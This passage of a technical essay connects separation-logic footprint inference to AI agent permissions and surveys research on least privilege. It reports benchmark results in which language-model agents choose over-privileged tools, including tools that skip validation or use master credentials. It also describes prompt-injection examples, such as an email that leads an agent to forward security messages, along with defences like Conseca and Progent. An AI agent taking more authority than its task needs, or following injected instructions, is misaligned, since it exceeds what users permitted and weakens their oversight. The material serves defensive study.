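Memory that a program never accesses can still affect its result. A program that allocates a cell, stores its address in x, and immediately frees the cell runs safely on the empty heap, yet Raza and Gardner also count every one-cell heap among its footprints. This is because, under their definition, a local command run on a larger heap must leave the added part unchanged but may have fewer possible outcomes. Here, if a cell already exists at address l, the program cannot end with x = l.

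A state is a footprint, roughly, if the program's behaviour there does not follow from its behaviour on smaller states. The one-cell heap at l is a footprint because the program's behaviour on the empty heap does not rule out x = l. A heap with cells at both l and m is not a footprint, because the program's behaviour there follows from its behaviour on the one-cell heaps at l and m, which rules out x = l and x = m respectively. Raza and Gardner prove that footprints in this sense are the only states essential to a complete specification.

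The missing information can change what a program does next. In an earlier version of the example, by Hongseok Yang, the program then sets z to 0 if the address it received was 1, and to 1 otherwise. If address 1 already has a cell, z is always set to 1. The program neither reads nor writes that cell, so the cell would not appear in a log of memory accesses.

The same thing happens with files. Many browsers save a download as report.pdf, or as report (1).pdf if the first name is taken, so the new file's name depends on a file that the browser never opens. In the report plan, the inferred precondition required the name t to be free, but only because the contract for create contained unused(t). If the contract had not included free names as part of the state, the analyser could not have found this requirement.

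### Effects outside the contracts

Bi-abduction can describe only the effects that the contracts mention. In the report plan, the contract for `query` covers the sales table and the output file. The database may also write to an audit log, and its provider may charge for each query, but neither effect is in the footprint. A plan that runs the query 10,000 times has the same footprint as one that runs it once.

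Reading has a lasting effect too. Under its contract, read leaves the file unchanged, but the file's content may remain in the agent's context, the text the language model works from, and a later step may send it elsewhere. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose tracking this with labels. When an agent gains access to untrusted input, sensitive data or a channel to the outside, its session receives a label for it, and no session may collect all three. The labels remain after the agent gives up the access because it may still have the information. The paper presents a design and leaves open how well it would work in practice.

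Some harm doesn't involve a tool call. For example, an instruction hidden in an email might lead an agent to give its user a false summary. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a policy, but acknowledges that the system doesn't address such attacks. When Progent runs as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, it also can't check calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls never reach the proxy.

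Abductor assumes that unknown code has no side effects, which leaves a similar gap in the footprint. Calls to unknown code are also the main source of false alarms in Pulse-X.

In *Discovering Specifications for Unknown Procedures*, Craciun, Luo and colleagues start with a caller's specification and use abduction to infer what the unknown procedure it calls would have to require and guarantee. For example, if the caller must return a list and returns the unknown procedure's result unchanged, that procedure has to return a list. The inferred specification covers the behaviour that the caller depends on, but the procedure may do other things. An operator could use such a specification as a limit on an unknown tool, but not as evidence of what the tool touches.

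### What others do in response

Suppose an agent can send email but can't make payments. It sends an invoice to the accounts department, where a second agent reads it and pays. The first agent's footprint includes the mailbox but not the bank account. That footprint is correct, because the email tool doesn't access the account, which the second agent changes later.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such connections before anything runs. The method builds a graph of a company's agents and draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. It draws the arrow only if the resources involved are far enough apart in the company's structure, and the company chooses this threshold. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach by following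 the arrows. In the example, it would include the payment.

The graph also covers agents that approve access for others. Such an agent may be unable to read sensitive data, so it would look harmless in a review of its own permissions.

Parisel describes the graph as a conservative screening model. An arrow shows that one agent might influence another, but not that the second would comply. The graph contains only agents, so if a human clerk reads the invoice, the company has to account for the clerk's response in some other way.

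### Plans that use more than the task needs

An accurate footprint may also contain access that the task didn't require. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. One common type of access token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on all the repositories open to the user. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

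Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents choose more authority than they need. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. All six can complete the task, but three have higher privileges than the others. The three lower-privilege tools at first return temporary errors unrelated to privilege, and the agent has up to five turns. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

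Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made it much more common. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Newer models may behave differently.

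In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's reporting manager. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, which notifies people and writes an audit log. One of the higher-privilege tools updates all corporate directories with master credentials. If a plan calls that tool, bi-abduction will include every directory in the footprint, even with correct contracts. A sandbox that granted permissions based on this footprint would authorise more access than the task needs.

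Another higher-privilege tool writes directly to the employee database and bypasses validation. Its excess privilege is harder to see because it may touch fewer resources than the ordinary tool, changing one field without writing to the audit log. Someone who chose the plan with the smaller footprint would then choose the wrong one.

Most models used excess authority most often when a stronger tool offered administrator rights or skipped a safeguard, and least often when it affected more users or systems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 72.7% for administrator rights, 74.1% for skipped safeguards and 28.3% for wider scope. A list of resources shows wider scope well, but it may not show administrator rights or skipped safeguards at all.

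Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested whether agents choose better when they know how powerful each tool is. They ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a note such as "administer, cost 9/10" to every tool description. These notes reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant notes in the same format did not help.

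On most models, though, the notes mainly delayed the use of a higher-privilege tool until the agent had tried every ordinary one. The notes worked better with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. In the best case, the combination raised the share of scenarios completed without any higher-privilege tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

The labels required judgement. A language model drafted them, and an independent human rater agreed with the final privilege class for 82% of the tools in a sample. Most disagreements were about whether a tool that writes data should count as administrative.

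The agent had access to all the tools in these scenarios, so even a correct permission doesn't guarantee that an agent will use only what it needs. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that fulfils the user's request, but acknowledge that this set is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance". Any tool that enforces this limit therefore has to get the set from another source.

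### Permissions written by people

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the permitted footprint of ordinary software usually comes from the developer or from an analysis of the code. But the developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know what its users will ask for. If an agent always works on the same kind of process, though, an expert can describe that process in advance.

Sterling's method starts with an ontology, a structured description of the things and processes in a field of work. For each process, a language model lists what the process must read or write, which Sterling calls the process's state footprint. The model groups processes with similar footprints into roles and gives each role the union of the footprints in its group. An agent in that role sees only this part of the state. Unlike the footprints that Infer computes, these come from a description of the work and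 not from the agent's code or behaviour.

The agents can't change the state themselves. They send proposed changes to a central program, which accepts a change only if the result satisfies a list of rules about the whole state. This handles the shared budget and a more complicated case from healthcare billing. An Arizona health programme allows a patient with more than 90 days of abstinence up to three definitive drug tests in 90 days. After a positive result, the limit is one test in seven days.

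Suppose such a patient has a negative definitive test on 23 March. On 26 March, a quick test detects opioids and the provider orders another definitive test to confirm the result. A billing agent that still has the old abstinence record would conclude that the programme covers the new definitive test. The central program also has the quick test's result, so it can determine that the weekly limit now applies.

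Sterling proves that if the starting state satisfies the rules, every later state will too, whatever the agents propose. The proof doesn't show that the rules express the real policy, and the system would enforce them even if they didn't. A role's permission may also be wider than necessary at any given moment, because it includes the footprints of several processes. Sterling reports deriving agents in this way for seven fields, but doesn't measure how often the resulting roles are right.

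### Permissions generated from the request

An assistant that handles arbitrary requests needs a new permission for each one. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, which uses a language model to write a policy when each request arrives. The model's input includes the request, the tool documentation and information the developer trusts, such as the user's contacts and folder names. It excludes the contents of emails and files, where an attacker could hide instructions. An ordinary program then checks every action against the policy.

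In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids delete_email and allows send_email only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". Each rule comes with a human-readable reason. The policy limits some values as well as places, but imperfectly, since it would block an urgent reply with the subject "Server down".

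Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email, with five trials of each.

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocks inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| No changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The test for inappropriate actions included an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had asked only for help categorising email. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The results are encouraging, but they come from a prototype and a small set of invented tasks.

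Tsai and Bagdasarian describe two basic limitations of Conseca. The policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants, and because the model can't read untrusted data, it can't work out which actions to allow when a user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Conseca for assuming that the policy generator is safe. Tsai and Bagdasarian state this assumption openly, and keeping untrusted data away from the generator makes it more plausible, but the model can still misjudge an honest request.

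Progent lets the policy change as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model therefore proposes to allow reading email, looking up the user's Slack details and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes to restrict posts to that name.

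A solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows nothing that the current one blocks, Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. This prevents a hidden instruction from silently widening the policy, for example by getting the language model to propose allowing email to an attacker.

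Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. In both tests, it approved every expansion automatically, so the low rates reflect the quality of the generated policies, not the approval step. On AgentDojo, it also allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, so the AgentDojo figures are weak evidence of how well it limits reading.

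When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the success rate fell to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so there are few requests to review. But users may be less careful than the reviewer in a test. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Progent's policies can also be too narrow, as its false blocks in the Agent-Sentry tests showed.

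### A sketch completed by inference

A person can also write part of a specification and let a tool infer the rest. *Quiver* (Spies, Gäher and colleagues, 2024) does this for programs. The user provides a sketch of the specification, and Quiver completes it by abduction and proves the result correct in the proof assistant Coq. Spies and colleagues tested it on code that included parts of popular open-source libraries, and report that users need to provide much less guidance than in traditional verification.

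Klose (2026), in *Abductive Inference of Separation Logic Specifications*, reports that an implementation for the verification system Viper infers over 80% of the specifications needed to prove memory safety for a varied set of programs. But even a complete specification for memory safety would not define what a program is allowed to do. The faulty logout procedure, for example, is memory-safe whenever its precondition holds.

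How much a sketch adds depends on what its author thought to include. Suppose a programmer's sketch for logout requires only that the session record exist at the start and be gone at the end. To complete it, the tool has to add the cache to the precondition, which gives the same specification as before. If the sketch also requires the cache to survive, the tool can't find a usable completion, and the programmer learns that something is wrong.

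### Comparing the two footprints

The logout example suggests that an inferred footprint is more useful when compared with a permitted one. A person or a separate system states the permitted footprint, an analyser infers the actual one, and someone reviews the difference. For logout, the permitted footprint contains only the session record, while the inferred one also contains the cache. The reviewer can find this difference without waiting for a caller to fail.

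The report plan shows how this might work for an agent. Suppose that, in the version where config contains the output path c, the user has allowed the agent to read the sales and returns tables, overwrite the file report, and create and delete temporary files.

| Resource | Plan | Permission | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| config | Read | None | Ask the user, or remove the step |
| sales | Read | Read | None needed |
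| returns | Not used | Read | Withhold access for this run |
| Temporary file t | Create, use and delete | Create, use and delete | None needed |
| File named by c | Overwrite | Overwrite report only | After reading config, check that c is report |

The last row deals with the value-dependent part of the footprint. If config contains "sales", the check fails and the plan stops before it can overwrite the sales table. Bi-abduction alone identified the write to c, but rejecting a particular file requires the permission.

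Each unpermitted access is either a mistake in the plan or an omission from the permission, and the reviewer has to decide which. In the table, the plan reads config because that file determines where the report goes, so the user would probably extend the permission. In the original version, the plan never uses what it reads from config, so removing the step would make more sense. The reviewer doesn't need to decide anything about permitted resources that the plan doesn't use. The sandbox can block them for this run, which also limits what an attacker could do with them.

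If the comparison finds no unpermitted access, and the footprint came from correct contracts and a sound analysis of the whole plan, then every run from a state satisfying the inferred precondition stays within the permission. An overly specific precondition makes this guarantee less useful because it covers fewer starting states. A footprint taken from a trace provides no such guarantee, since later runs may make accesses that the trace doesn't contain. But if a trace does contain an unpermitted access, that is enough to show that the agent exceeded its permission.

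The comparison can reveal only what both footprints can express. If the permission covers overwriting the report, the comparison won't reveal a wrong figure in it or a payment that someone makes because of that figure. The user can add rules about values, as in Conseca and Progent, or require approval before the report goes to anyone who might act on it.

The permission also has to come from something other than the plan. If a language model reads the plan and writes a permission to match, the two will agree even when the plan is wrong. Conseca avoids this by generating its policy from the request before the agent proposes any action. An operator who approves an inferred footprint without checking it against the request is also deriving the permission from the footprint, so the limits on the plan come from the plan itself.
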